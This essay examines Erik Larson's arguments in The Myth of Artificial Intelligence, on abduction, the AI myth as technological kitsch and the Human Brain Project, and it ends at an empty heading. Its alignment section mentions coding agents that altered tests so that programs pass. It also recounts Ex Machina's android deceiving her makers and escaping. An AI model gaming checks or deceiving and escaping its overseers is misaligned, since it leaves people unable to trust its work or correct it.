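# Erik J. Larson on AI as "technological kitsch" and the harm the AI myth does to science

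## Who Larson is and what he calls the AI myth

Erik J. Larson (born 1971) is an American computer scientist, entrepreneur and writer, best known for *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence: Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do* (Harvard University Press, 2021). Larson argues in the book that the methods dominating AI research will not produce human-level intelligence, and that the widespread belief that they will is harming both culture and science. His claim about harm depends partly on his claim about the methods, because the money and attention given to them would seem much less wasteful if they worked.

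Larson came to the subject through natural language processing, which tries to get computers to handle ordinary human language. In the early 2000s he worked for Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, a long-running attempt to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In 2009 he took a PhD in philosophy at the University of Texas at Austin and founded a company, with money from the US defence research agency DARPA, to sort text documents automatically. In Farsight's interview *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, he traced the book to the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. When Larson first read Kurzweil's prediction that computers would match people by 2029, he thought it might happen in the thirty years remaining. By 2005 he thought that twenty more years would not be enough without a breakthrough nobody could foresee.

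He has written the newsletter Colligo since August 2023, and in September 2026 he founded the Larson Institute for Intelligence and Agency. He is also a fellow of the Discovery Institute. He wrote *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance* (2025) for its news site Mind Matters, which asks for donations in the name of "human exceptionalism". The Thiel Foundation gave him a two-year grant towards a second book. Readers may want to keep these backers in mind, though their support doesn't determine whether his argument is sound.

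As of December 2026, his next book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, written with the venture investor Chee-We Ng for MIT Press, appears not to have been published yet. The Book Company's listing for *Augmented Human Intelligence* (2026) gave an expected release date of 27 October 2026. In *After AI*, a 2026 newsletter essay, Larson said publication had been delayed until January, and one bookseller's entry for Larson and Ng (2027) gives 11 May 2027.

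### What the myth is

Larson defines the AI myth as the belief that human-level AI is inevitable and that we have "already embarked on the path" to it, with superintelligence (machines far beyond any human mind) to follow. He rejects both claims, writing of the second, "We have not." A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone might think that human-level AI is inevitable in the long run but current research is a dead end, or that current research is on the right path but war, cost or regulation could still stop it.

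Larson does not claim that human-level AI is impossible, although the "Can't" in his book's subtitle suggests he does. William Hasselberger's review of the book in The New Atlantis, *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, quotes him calling its eventual arrival a "scientific unknown". Larson told Farsight that since nature has produced general intelligence, people should eventually manage it too. Cox (2024) reads him the same way in *The myth of artificial intelligence*, and faults him for never asking whether computation might be incapable of replicating human thought, or whether building human-level AI is desirable.

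Larson traces the myth to what he calls the intelligence error, the idea that human intelligence is nothing more than calculation and problem-solving. He discusses this error in his first chapter (from page 9) and blames much of it on Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science. He writes that such early mistakes led to "a theoretical impasse at the heart of AI" (page 31). He then uses logic to explain what the mistakes left out.

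### Deduction, induction and abduction

Following the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, Larson divides inference into deduction, induction and abduction. An inference is a step from what one already believes to a further conclusion. In the Farsight interview, Larson illustrated deduction and abduction with rain and wet streets, and the example can easily be extended to induction.

If you know that rain makes streets wet and you hear rain on the roof, you can conclude by deduction that the street is wet. If both starting points are true, the conclusion must be true too, but deduction only draws out what the starting points already contain.

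You learned that rain makes streets wet by induction: you saw rain and wet roads together on many days and generalised from those days to the rest. Induction goes beyond the cases you have seen, so it can be wrong about the next one, such as a covered arcade that stays dry in the rain.

Now suppose you wake to silence and see a wet road. Rain makes streets wet, so perhaps it rained in the night. This is abduction, a step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. The hypothesis may be wrong because, as Larson says, a fire hydrant may have broken. If you then see that the roofs and parked cars are dry, you reject the rain hypothesis and consider the hydrant.

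Deduction goes from "if A, then B" and A to the conclusion B. Induction goes from many cases of A with B to the rule "if A, then B". Abduction starts from the rule and B, and works back to A. As deduction, this would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because things other than A might have produced B. A burst main, a street sweeper or a film crew could all wet a road, for example. The rule does not rank the possible causes, and the list of them has no natural end. Yet people guess a plausible one almost at once, in Larson's words, "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities". He thinks nobody understands how they do it.

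### The argument from abduction

Larson first argues that intelligence needs abduction. "Abduction is inference that sits at the center of all intelligence", he writes on page 174. His more dramatic examples are Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the planets before the data favoured it, and Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin, who works out from a baffling murder scene that the killer was an orangutan. Everyday examples matter more for AI. On pages 212 and 213, in chapter 14, Larson describes the inferences a reader makes in following a mundane story about a man buying groceries. The New Atlantis review takes another example from the philosopher John Haugeland: "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could be the bathtub, but nobody reads the sentence that way, because nobody would store a dry raincoat in a wet bathtub. Larson thinks ordinary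 understanding is full of such guesses about what would make sense of the words.

His second step is that machine learning supplies only induction. Chapter 11 (from page 133) explains how it works. Engineers give the system pictures with labels such as "horse", and the system adjusts a statistical model until the model labels enough of them correctly. It then labels new pictures. Larson says this method has two limits, which he calls the empirical constraint and the frequency assumption. Under the empirical constraint, the system can use only features it can extract from the data by itself, so human knowledge about a picture is no use to it unless people can put that knowledge into every future picture. Under the frequency assumption, a feature counts for more the more often it turns up. Both limits make sarcasm hard to detect. If someone writes "Get me some sunscreen!" in a post about a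 blizzard, no word in the sentence marks the joke, and people mean such sentences literally far more often than not, so an advertising system offers sunscreen when it should offer heated socks.

Larson's other example of the limits of induction is an old one from philosophy. A farmer feeds a turkey every day, and it grows more confident that it will be fed until it is killed on Christmas Eve. More data of the same kind would not have saved it. Larson doesn't think the older style of AI, which made deductions from hand-written rules, solves the problem either. He told Farsight that a real environment holds so much context that the rules need further rules for when they apply, and the system soon becomes intractable.

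Larson's third step is that no one knows how to get from induction to abduction. He calls success at narrow tasks "low-hanging fruit", with "no known path from the one to the other". Once a model saturates, further examples no longer improve it. He draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose "ladder of causation" has three rungs: seeing which things go together, intervening in the world, and imagining how things might have gone otherwise. Data analysis stays on the bottom rung, and Larson says that climbing higher would take new theories of inference that nobody has.

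### Hard to program, or impossible?

A reviewer in The Independent Review, the journal of the Independent Institute, reduced Larson's argument to a syllogism: human-level intelligence requires abduction, no one knows how to program abduction, so computers do not have human-level intelligence. The reviewer found the book illuminating about language but doubted the first premise, because philosophers still dispute what abduction is and how people use it. Larson takes advantage of this vagueness, using the word as "a kind of catch-all for human intelligence". The reviewer accepted the second premise but pointed out that Larson makes a compelling case only that programming abduction is difficult and gives no solid argument that it is impossible. The reviewer therefore suggested that "Don't" would have been a better word for the subtitle than "Can't".

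Larson can accept the point about difficulty with little harm to his argument, since he only denies inevitability. The objection that "abduction" is a catch-all term is more serious. Following Peirce, Larson counts even recognising an azalea as an abductive guess made from raw sense data. Yet by 2021 image classifiers were labelling flowers well, and on Larson's own description they did it by induction. Either recognising a flower does not require abduction, or induction can sometimes produce the same result. If the term covers both recognising an azalea and Copernicus's reasoning, it cannot cleanly separate what machines can do from what they cannot.

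There is also a gap between the second premise and the conclusion. "No one knows how to program abduction" implies "no machine performs it" only if machines have just the abilities that people know how to write down. But engineers train a system and find out afterwards what it can do. Larson closes the gap by claiming that machine learning is only induction. That describes how a model gets its abilities, but does not by itself show that the finished model can only extend patterns it has seen. Larson needed evidence for this, and in 2021 machines' poor performance at reading provided it.

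Hasselberger, in The New Atlantis, made the opposite criticism, that Larson had set the bar too low. He argued that an ambiguous sentence still has a definite right interpretation, which a programmer could imagine training an algorithm to find. Friendship, grief and open-ended conversation have no right answer of this kind, and only a creature that cares how its life goes can understand them. This was a shrewd forecast of which of Larson's tests AI would pass first. Viraj Kulkarni's review in The Wire Science, *In Erik Larson's New Book, a Cogent Case Against the Inevitability of True AI*, made the more basic complaint that Larson never says what intelligence is and simply assumes that the human kind is the only one.

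### What Larson conceded in 2026

In *After AI*, Larson reports that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable on the market, could handle his own test questions. He belongs to a class action against Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which he says used his book as training data and then "impressively went about answering the hard natural language questions" he had set as notorious challenges for AI. He does not say which questions. Nor does he discount the result on the grounds that the model had already seen them in training, though a sceptic could. He calls the change a "quantum jump" in capability and notes that it came in his own field.

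This is a serious concession because he had based his claim on language. He had told Farsight that passing a legitimate test of language understanding would convince him an AI was intelligent, and had predicted that a language model would not grasp the difference between a person riding a horse and a horse riding a person.

Larson could respond in one of three ways. He could say that the model performs abduction, in which case training on data produced it and the supposedly missing path exists. He could say that his questions never required abduction, and give up his best evidence that ordinary understanding depends on it. Or he could say that the model reaches the answers abduction would reach without performing it. He already took this third position in Larson (2025), which places language models in a category of "Wide AI", between narrow systems and AGI, and in the companion essay for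 Mind Matters, where he calls them "induction engines, not minds", citing their invented facts and brittle reasoning. The publisher's description of the book by Larson and Ng has the same idea, "statistical induction at scale". The position is coherent, but if right answers to hard questions are not evidence of abduction, he can no longer use those questions to test for it and needs to explain what would count as evidence.

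Research has not settled whether language models only do induction, as Larson claims. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) introduced Elenchos, a test of how well language models infer hidden hypotheses that would explain observed behaviour. They say this ability "remains poorly understood", which gives Larson's view some support but falls well short of confirming it.

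In *After AI*, Larson still maintains a different complaint, that the advance taught us little. He says it came from relaxing a constraint. Earlier language systems read a sentence step by step and tended to lose track of distant words. In 2017 Google researchers published a design that relied instead on attention, a mechanism that lets a model weigh all the words in a sequence against one another at once. He attributes the rest to enormous computing power and most of the writing on the internet. Larson calls this "a tweak", nothing like special relativity. "We didn't learn anything interesting about ourselves", he writes, and he says cognitive science has gained nothing. All of that could be true even if the machine reasoned superbly. His emphasis had therefore moved by 2026 from his 2021 claim that the approach did not lead to human-level AI to how little anyone had learned from it.

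### The three harms

Larson argues throughout the book that the myth does harm. The chapter and page numbers here come from the table of contents printed with his *Introduction*. In chapter 6 (from page 60), he calls the myth "technological kitsch", a simple and emotionally satisfying story about machines and people, and says it misleads culture. Broad (2021), in *Ghosts in the machine*, highlights Larson's related warning that overconfidence in machines lowers people's appreciation of human intelligence. In chapters 16 and 17 (from pages 245 and 263), Larson argues that the myth misdirected money and talent in brain research, and his chief example is the European Union's Human Brain Project. In chapter 18 (from page 269), he takes up the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning about science on very large budgets and argues that faith in data and computing devalues the individual scientists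 who have ideas.

Some of these charges depend more than others on the argument from abduction. A story can be kitsch even if its prediction comes true, and a brain project can be badly conceived whatever language models turn out to do. The complaint about scientists depends more on that argument, because Larson assumes that only people can form hypotheses, so moving money from people to machines produces fewer of them. If machines can form good hypotheses too, he needs another reason to object to moving the money.

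## Why Larson calls the AI myth technological kitsch

Larson makes his charge about culture in chapter 6, which opens with Milan Kundera's novel *The Unbearable Lightness of Being*, set in Prague. In Larson's retelling, the Soviet secret police hounded Czech writers and artists to suicide after the invasion of 1968, and party officials then praised them at their funerals for their devotion to the state. Kundera called the culture behind those speeches kitsch. Larson applies the word to the AI myth, though he grants that nobody forces anyone to believe in superintelligent machines. He thinks the AI myth, like the culture Kundera described, replaces difficult discussion about people and societies with a simple story.

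### The two ingredients

Larson uses "kitsch" in an older German sense, exaggerated sentiment in any field, rather than the usual modern sense of tacky art or decoration. Kitsch in this sense involves "a simplification of complicated ideas", and it offers easy solutions that "sweep away, with emotion," the questions people have about life (page 61). His "perfect example" is the dream that a superintelligent android will one day remake society and free everyone from the old arguments about God, mind, freedom and the good life.

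Larson thinks the simplification began with Turing's intelligence error. Jack Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, then proposed that intelligent machines would necessarily lead to superintelligent ones. Once the public accepted this, Larson says, people could retell human purpose and history in terms of computation (page 62).

Larson considers the AI myth kitsch whether it inspires hope of utopia or dread of apocalypse. He calls the apocalyptic version "a sort of campfire horror story", but thinks it can also be comforting. At the end of the book (pages 280 and 281), he writes that if humanity has run out of ideas, the myth is a "darkly comforting fairy tale" in which something great and alive must rise from our ashes.

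Larson applies the word "kitsch" to a story people tell about machines, which could be kitsch even if the machines wrote superb poetry. Other writers use "AI kitsch" for the pictures and text that AI systems generate. Seth Davis, in the University of Pittsburgh's *ai kitsch*, applies it to crude generated art that people enjoy ironically or because it confirms a comforting view of the world. Like Larson, he cites Kundera. *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, from Saarland University, gives the example of a generated poem that recognisably imitates Byron but strings together shallow tropes.

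### From Comte to the builder

Larson says kitsch usually grows out of a larger system of thought. For the Soviets that system was Marxism, and for believers in the AI myth it is technoscience. Larson traces technoscience to Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century French philosopher who helped found sociology. Comte held that the human mind and society pass through religious and philosophical stages before they reach science. He thought science would then explain the nature of all things, and the technology built on it would make lives longer, better and more meaningful. He even wanted a secular "religion of humanity" to replace the Church.

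Larson sets two critics against Comte (pages 63 and 64). Nietzsche, in Larson's paraphrase, thought technoscience might help us live longer but could not make us wiser. Dostoevsky defended a person's own caprice, however wild, as the one good that no system can classify. Both asked what a full person would be like, while Comte described the advance of something outside us. Larson thinks Comte still made a large claim about people: if technoscience answers human problems, older ideas of a person, as God's creation or as a seeker of wisdom, no longer matter.

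In a passage that Engadget printed as an excerpt, Larson (2021) develops this idea by drawing on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. (He ties her phrase "the banality of evil" to the Nuremberg trials, but she coined it for the trial of Adolf Eichmann in Jerusalem.) The classical view defines human beings as *Homo sapiens*, wise man, distinguished by wisdom and knowledge. Larson takes from Arendt the idea that adopting technoscience as a worldview redefines them as *Homo faber*, man the builder, whose defining ability is *techne*, the knowledge of how to make things. The dangers are that nothing then restrains technological development and that people start to treat each technical success as a discovery about themselves.

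Larson himself adds that if building is what makes us human, it is hard to say what is special about us, since bees build hives. A person also starts to look like something that can be built, because a person is supposedly nothing more than a superior builder. AI becomes the builder's last project, "in effect, building ourselves". Larson says the project "would not make sense" if the traditional ideas of humanity had survived.

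The *Homo faber* argument is weakest where it moves from seeing people as builders to believing that they can build a mind. Someone could think that making things is the best part of human nature and still doubt that anyone can make a mind, or could prize wisdom above everything and think a machine might have it. Whether people can build a mind depends on what minds are. Larson addresses that separately in chapter 7, where he says that equating minds with computers is philosophy, not science (page 69). The *Homo faber* argument explains why AI appeals to so many people better than it explains why they think it will work.

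At the end of Chapter 6, Larson discusses the word "technoscience" (pages 66 and 67). He says scientific theory is like a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece that fits leaves fewer choices for the rest, whereas inventions multiply because each one makes others possible. Kurzweil's forecasts rely on the way inventions multiply. But a theory of intelligence would develop like other scientific theories, so a curve drawn through past inventions can't predict when we will have one.

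### Ava and the calculator

Larson's main example of the story is Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2015), which he discusses on pages 78 to 80. Nathan, a reclusive inventor, invites a young man called Caleb to test whether an android named Ava can convince him that she is conscious, even though he can see that she is a machine. She outwits both men and escapes, leaving Nathan dead and Caleb sure to die. Outside she sees vivid colour, which Larson takes as the film's proof that she is conscious. He calls the film a "full-throated depiction of the myth" because it shows the moment when machines overtake people altogether.

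Larson also admires *Ex Machina*. He uses Ava to illustrate kitsch in chapter 6, but in chapter 7 he calls the film "practically Shakespearean" and "a great human story". A drama about exploitation, desire and liberation hardly sweeps away the hard questions about minds, so the film doesn't seem to be kitsch by Larson's own definition. The best way to reconcile the two chapters is through his remark on page 72 that AI mythology is "not all bad" because it keeps alive an old longing to create life, and that the harm begins "when myth masquerades as science and certainty". On this reading, Garland's film is a work of art, and futurists produce the kitsch when they treat it as a forecast.

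Larson divides believers in the AI myth into two camps (page 84). "Kurzweilians" expect machines with emotions, motives and rich spiritual lives. "Russellians" follow Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), and want to keep science fiction such as *Ex Machina* out of the discussion. Russell defines intelligence as achieving objectives and sets consciousness aside. Larson complains that this definition covers everything from Einstein to a daisy turning towards the sun, and that it narrows the gap between people and machines only by lowering our view of people. He also complains that it makes the dream of AI less appealing. Nobody gets excited about a superintelligent robot vacuum cleaner, he says, and an intelligence with no feelings or common sense is just "a calculator".

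### Possible, inevitable and true

That last complaint is odd in a book against the myth, as the Independent Institute's reviewer noticed. The reviewer accused Larson of vacillating because he mocks the fictional machines that embody human-level AI, yet insists that only such a machine is true AI and keeps calling it the goal or the dream. The reviewer quoted Larson's phrase "emotional lighthouse" as a sign of his attachment. But on page 76 Larson applies the phrase to the myth, to explain why people care about AI, so it is weaker evidence than the reviewer supposed. Still, Larson goes on to treat the sober alternative as a disappointment.

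The usual defence is that Larson attacks only the claim of inevitability. The reviewer conceded this, and Dembski's friendlier *Review of Erik Larson’s THE MYTH OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2021) made the same point. This answers the charge of contradiction, because a doctor can hope for a cure for Alzheimer's disease and still object when a drug company says one is bound to arrive by 2029.

It doesn't save the argument in chapter 6, though, because neither ingredient of kitsch depends on inevitability. A person who gives human-level AI a one in ten chance, and hopes it will end arguments about God and freedom, is as guilty of kitsch as Kurzweil. The *Homo faber* argument goes further, because it is a criticism of the wish to build a mind at all, and Larson seems to share that wish. Ellen Broad came close to this point in Inside Story when she observed that he writes about what AI is and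 how researchers might reach it, but not why anyone should want to.

Larson could consistently argue that people should pursue human-level AI to find out what intelligence is, and that its builders went wrong by caring more about building the machine than about understanding intelligence. This would fit his statement on page 84 that the future intelligence of machines is a "scientific question", and would explain his later complaint that we learned nothing interesting about ourselves from language models. But he never sets out this position in chapter 6, where the whole pursuit of human-level AI looks like a symptom.

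Calling a belief kitsch also leaves open whether it is true. The belief that vaccination would rid the world of smallpox was simple and emotionally charged, and it turned out to be true. If people believe something because it comforts them, the number of believers is poor evidence for it, but calling the belief kitsch establishes no more than that. The label could also be applied to the opposite view, since the idea that no machine could ever match what is special about human beings is simple and comforting too.

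Larson therefore needs separate arguments that the forecasts are unfounded. Besides his argument from abduction, he offers one in chapter 7 from the philosopher Karl Popper, by way of Alasdair MacIntyre (pages 70 and 71). Suppose that someone in the Stone Age predicts the invention of the wheel. He has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so he invents it himself. So nobody can predict a radically new concept, and Larson thinks such a concept is needed before machines can understand language.

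The argument shows that nobody can describe a new concept in advance. People may still be able to predict that a problem will be solved, and the argument applies only if the solution requires a new concept. Larson cast doubt on whether that condition holds when he conceded in *After AI* that the models' progress with language came from a "tweak" and sheer scale. If so, much of what he thought needed a conceptual breakthrough was achieved without one.

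Confident forecasts have moved to the centre of policy discussion. McGlynn (2026), in *AI and the Myth of the Machine*, describes a Washington conference in April 2025 at which Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, set out a "San Francisco consensus" that AGI will arrive within three to five years and be able to extend its own capabilities without human input. This is close to what Larson means by the AI myth. It isn't obviously kitsch, because people can check a forecast with a deadline, and the forecast does not by itself settle any question about how to live.

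### Who is to blame for the alignment problem?

The alignment problem is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human interests and purposes. In chapter 18, *The End of Science?*, Larson says Russell is wrong about its cause (pages 278 and 279). He argues that AI systems pose this problem because "we've rushed them into positions of authority" and limitations they always had now matter, not because they are getting smart. His examples are a self-driving vehicle that hit a bus while avoiding a pylon, and Google Photos, which labelled a picture of two African-Americans as gorillas. Google responded by removing gorillas from the training images.

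These examples support Larson. The vehicle failed because it could not cope with an unusual situation, and a more capable one might have avoided the bus. But Russell was describing a different kind of failure, in which a system pursues the objective it was given and the objective is wrong. His present-day example, as Larson reports (page 80), is the software that selects web content to maximise advertising revenue. This software need not be brilliant to illustrate the problem. Russell worries that greater ability makes a badly chosen objective more dangerous.

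AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, show both kinds of failure in 2026. An agent may delete the wrong files because it misunderstood an instruction, which fits Larson's explanation well. But coding agents told to make a program pass its tests have sometimes altered the tests instead, and an agent has to be fairly capable to find that shortcut. Larson is right that an agent can do little damage until someone gives it access to files and accounts. Yet companies grant that authority largely because agents have become more capable, so he has no good reason to treat authority and ability as rival explanations.

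Larson has a deeper objection to Russell on page 81. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is told to make paper clips and converts everything, including people, into paper clip factories. Larson replies that a machine with superhuman intelligence would have common sense, and might realize that it shouldn't destroy the people who buy paper clips. This confuses knowing what people want with caring about it. A con artist understands his victims well, and Ava defeats Nathan and Caleb because she understands them better than they understand her.

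Larson returned to the subject in "Mindless Machines, Mindless Myths", an August 2025 essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, which Mind Matters' *Erik J. Larson Reviews Sobering Recent Book on AI Shaping Society* (2025) quotes at length. He writes that there is "no evidence whatsoever" for machines coming alive, and that people who talk about alignment "smuggle in a theory of mind" while claiming to discuss only optimisation. This criticism is fair when someone says an AI will "decide" it no longer wants us and doesn't explain further. Russell had already answered the general charge, in a passage Larson quotes in his book (page 78), by arguing that a chess program carries out a plan that beats you, and that you can predict this from its code without asking whether it is conscious.

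### The cultural argument in 2025

The essay reviews *Mindless* (2024) by the economist Robert Skidelsky, and it moves Larson's cultural argument from future machines to present ones. Larson recalls that in the late 1990s people expected the internet to be "bottom-up, decentralized, emancipatory". Instead, he says, the following years brought a wider wealth gap, insecure work, two long wars, a financial collapse, and a web used to manipulate people. The internet story also fits his 2021 definition of technological kitsch. It is a better example than AI in one respect, because readers can compare the promise with the outcome, though the web had little to do with some items on his list, such as the wars.

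Following Skidelsky, Larson says we now live in a "machine civilization", in which technical systems indifferent to context or value increasingly determine how people work, remember and even grieve. Yet Mind Matters quotes him tracing the trouble to "the stories we've told" about machines and ourselves, not to the machines. That may be partly right for the people who build and fund these systems, because a story about liberation can win money and deflect criticism. It is less convincing for everyone else. A feed designed to hold people's attention for advertisers works just as well on a teenager who has never heard of superintelligence, and rejecting the AI myth would not necessarily make it easier for her to put the phone down.

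## Brain simulation and theories of the neocortex

Larson's complaint about brain science is easier to check than his complaint about culture because it concerns particular projects with budgets and deadlines. On 22 July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain on a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, adding that if it worked, a hologram would talk to the audience. The European Commission later awarded €1 billion to the Human Brain Project (HBP), which grew out of his plan. Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* (2019), published on the tenth anniversary of the talk, reported that he had not succeeded.

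Larson criticised the Human Brain Project in "Big Neuroscience", an essay for the journal Inference in July 2015, and again in "AI Mythology Invades Neuroscience", chapter 16 of his book (from page 245). He argues that the project's backers expected data and computing power to make up for the lack of a theory of the brain.

### How Markram planned to build a brain

Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung explained the method in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Researchers first catalogue the types of neuron to get a "parts list" for the brain. They then measure how cells of each type behave electrically in the laboratory, build a model of that type, and use it for every neuron of the type, much as an engineer assumes that all resistors behave alike.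 Each model neuron has hundreds of electrical compartments that affect one another, to approximate the millions of ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) in a real cell.

Seung credited Markram for the realism of these neurons, but his main criticism was about how to connect them. Nobody had a connectome of the cortex, a complete map of the connections between its neurons, so Markram could not copy the wiring into the computer.

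Markram thinks a complete map of the brain is out of reach, because brains differ by species, age and disease and never stop changing. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, published shortly before the January 2026 Davos meeting, he said researchers probably need to map only about 1% of the brain and can predict the other 99%. He said the brain is so well organised that it resembles a massive puzzle in which each piece shows where many others go.

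Once the computer has filled in the gaps, it runs the simulation and researchers watch what emerges. Scientists anywhere would be able to book time on the simulated brain for virtual experiments. Markram spoke of "computer-based drug trials" for psychiatric and neurological diseases.

The plan addressed a real problem. Neuroscience produces far more results than anyone can put together. Peter Dayan of University College London accepted this, though he strongly opposed the HBP. He pointed out that the field's big annual meeting has 30,000 posters, and said it would be "lovely" to have a way to find out what is known. Markram thought the need was urgent. In a news feature that Weizmann USA reposted, he said that without an integrated view of the brain we won't understand disorders such as Alzheimer's disease.

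### The missing theory

The essay "'Swarm' Science" sets out the case against the HBP in more detail. The copy a blog posted as *On our latter day frankensteins and the end of science* (2017) is unsigned, but the essay is very probably Larson's, since the vocabulary and arguments are his throughout. It starts from the usual scientific method of proposing hypotheses and then designing experiments to test them. Markram hoped instead that explanation would "emerge" from a flood of data, and had said that the thousands of separate experiments were too much for people to understand. The essay replies that thousands of laboratories gain nothing by feeding their results into software that presupposes one theory of the brain, when "we don't have the necessary insights, yet".

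This seems to accuse Markram of both assuming a theory and lacking one. An argument in *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures* (Nautilus, April 2015) helps explain how both can be true. Anyone who simulates a brain has to choose a level of detail. To study a drug that acts on neurotransmitters, the chemicals neurons use to signal to one another, you might have to simulate molecules. To study how networks of neurons produce thought, you would simulate whole cells or something larger. Choosing a level therefore means guessing which parts of the brain matter for the question, and a good guess requires some idea of how the brain works. Weather forecasters know from fluid mechanics and thermodynamics that they can ignore individual molecules and calculate with pressure and temperature. Neuroscience has no comparable theory, so Markram had to choose without one.

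Leading neuroscientists made the same objection. Edvard Moser, who shared a 2014 Nobel Prize for research on brain function, told Nautilus that anyone simulating a brain has to "start with some hypothesis about how it works". Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, pointed out that nobody had a complete model of even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

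Eve Marder of Brandeis University thought Markram had misunderstood what models are for. In her view, a model should simplify to reveal general principles. If researchers try to include everything, she argued, they will have to make up the data they lack, and the result will be "as complex as the biological system, but wrong".

Markram has a reasonable answer to part of this. He told The Innovator that a digital brain gives researchers "X-Ray vision". Animal experiments need very expensive equipment to show one thing at a time, while a simulation shows what every neuron and synapse (the junction between two neurons) is doing. On this view, the simulation serves as a laboratory animal, and its complexity no more makes it a bad model than a rat's does.

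A simulated rat brain might not work like a real one, so researchers have to check it against real brains, and they can do that only where they have measurements. A simulation can also reproduce a behaviour without explaining it. If a simulated rat brain showed the electrical rhythms of sleep, somebody would still have to work out why rats sleep. Being able to test ideas much faster than on animals would be a real benefit, but a researcher would still have to come up with the ideas. Larson's objection is therefore convincing against the hope that a simulation will make theorists unnecessary, but it has much less force against using one as a laboratory tool.

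### Did the AI myth cause it?

Larson's distinctive claim is that the AI myth led to the mistake, but the evidence for this is weaker. According to *On our latter day frankensteins and the end of science*, the myth "drives the HBP vision explicitly". The essay argues that a reasonable person could back the project only by believing that big data and AI would somehow produce the missing theory along the way, because computers would keep getting "smarter".

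The publicity certainly contained some myth, such as the hologram. The introduction to *The Man Who Builds Brains* (Kushner, 2010), an interview for Discover magazine, also describes Markram as inching closer to "a truly conscious machine".

But the plan did not depend on computers getting smarter. A supercomputer needs no more intelligence to calculate the voltages in a model neuron than to calculate tomorrow's rain. A funder could think that machines will never understand anything and still pay for the simulation, expecting human scientists to interpret it. Moser and Marder criticised the plan without bringing in AI.

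Markram's own views don't fully fit Larson's diagnosis either. He told The Innovator that today's AI "captures knowledge, but it doesn't understand it", because it learns correlations and not causes. Larson makes nearly the same complaint in the book, using Pearl's ladder of causation. Markram shares the myth's belief that human-like AI is on its way, but he expects it to come from copying the brain. His company INAIT raised an initial $65 million and says it has solved how the brain learns cause and effect. He gave no test results in the interview, and customers were only then starting to try the company's first product, a business forecasting tool.

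The essay wrongly extends its charge to the BRAIN Initiative, which the Obama administration launched with $100 million and expected to grow to $3 billion over ten years. The initiative funds many separate projects, mostly to develop better tools for measuring brain activity, and a broad group of scientists helped set its priorities. Marder sat on its advisory committee. The essay says that collecting large sets of brain data is "not itself a bad thing", and anyone who thinks neuroscience lacks a theory should welcome tools that give theorists more to explain.

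### The revolt against the Human Brain Project

The Commission chose the HBP for a ten-year award in January 2013. Conflict over the project became public in 2014, after its leaders removed experimental cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces thought and perception, from its core. That July, Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva published an open letter to the Commission questioning the project's science. About 800 neuroscientists, including some Nobel laureates, signed it and threatened to boycott the HBP unless it was independently reviewed. Mainen told Nautilus that the discontent had existed before the letter.

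In March 2015 a mediation committee called for a complete overhaul of the HBP's scientific goals. It found that the simulation still represented "much of the core" of the project. Dayan, a committee member, said, "We all think it's a scientifically misguided endeavor." Markram lost his leadership post. The committee did not want to scrap the HBP, partly because other groups in the project were doing useful work on data storage, high-performance computing and even brain theory.

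The HBP's leaders then began describing the simulation as a tool for organising the world's neuroscience data. They said the HBP was always meant to be a technology project and that critics had misunderstood this. *The Human Brain Project*, a Neuron article by Amunts, Ebell and colleagues, gave the project's purpose in its subtitle as "Creating a European Research Infrastructure to Decode the Human Brain". The project later launched EBRAINS, a shared digital platform for brain data, models and tools.

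Some HBP scientists go further in defending the project, saying that journalists confused it with Blue Brain. They say that simulating a whole human brain cell by cell was Blue Brain's goal, and at most the goal of the one HBP subproject that Markram led. If so, it would be unfair to count the whole billion euros as the price of a failed simulation, and Larson's example would be much weaker. But the mediators placed the simulation near the centre of the project, and Nautilus found the new description hard to reconcile with the publicity that had sold the idea. The two accounts could both be true, since a simulation can take a modest part of a budget and still be the reason politicians approved it. That would support Larson's view that the story attracts money better than it would support his view of how scientists spent it.

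In October 2015, Scientific American offered a rival explanation, blaming the European Commission for mixing politics with scientific aims, allowing little transparency and exercising too little control. Andreas Herz, a computational neuroscientist in Munich who sat on the mediation committee, said "the real problem" was how the EU makes decisions, not the HBP itself. Neuroscientists had also worried about the project's management. Well before the open letter, some doubted that Markram would run a project open to ideas other than his own.

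This explains why the American programme provoked no comparable revolt, although enthusiasm for AI and big data was as strong in Washington as in Brussels. Larson's account leaves that difference unexplained. The comparison is imperfect, because the BRAIN Initiative had a more modest aim as well as more open planning. Still, scientists often have grand ideas that don't work, and a funder with good reviewers can turn them down or start them small. Bad governance probably explains how one contested idea got so much money with so little scrutiny, but not why the idea was so attractive. The dream of a talking digital brain must have added to its appeal.

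Blue Brain continued as a Swiss project until the end of 2024. Markram says it cost 330 million Swiss francs and involved about 1,100 scientists and engineers over some twenty years. They built parts of the mouse and rat brains and small pieces of the human brain. In 2025 he and his wife, the neuroscientist Kamila Markram, launched the Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that gives other researchers the software and data. He now says they could build even a human brain "if they have the money".

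This falls far short of the 2009 promise, though other researchers may find the pieces useful. The film-maker Noah Hutton, who followed Blue Brain for a decade, wrote in Scientific American that such hype often depends on "a selective amnesia for the unfulfilled promises of the past".

### What a wiring map can explain

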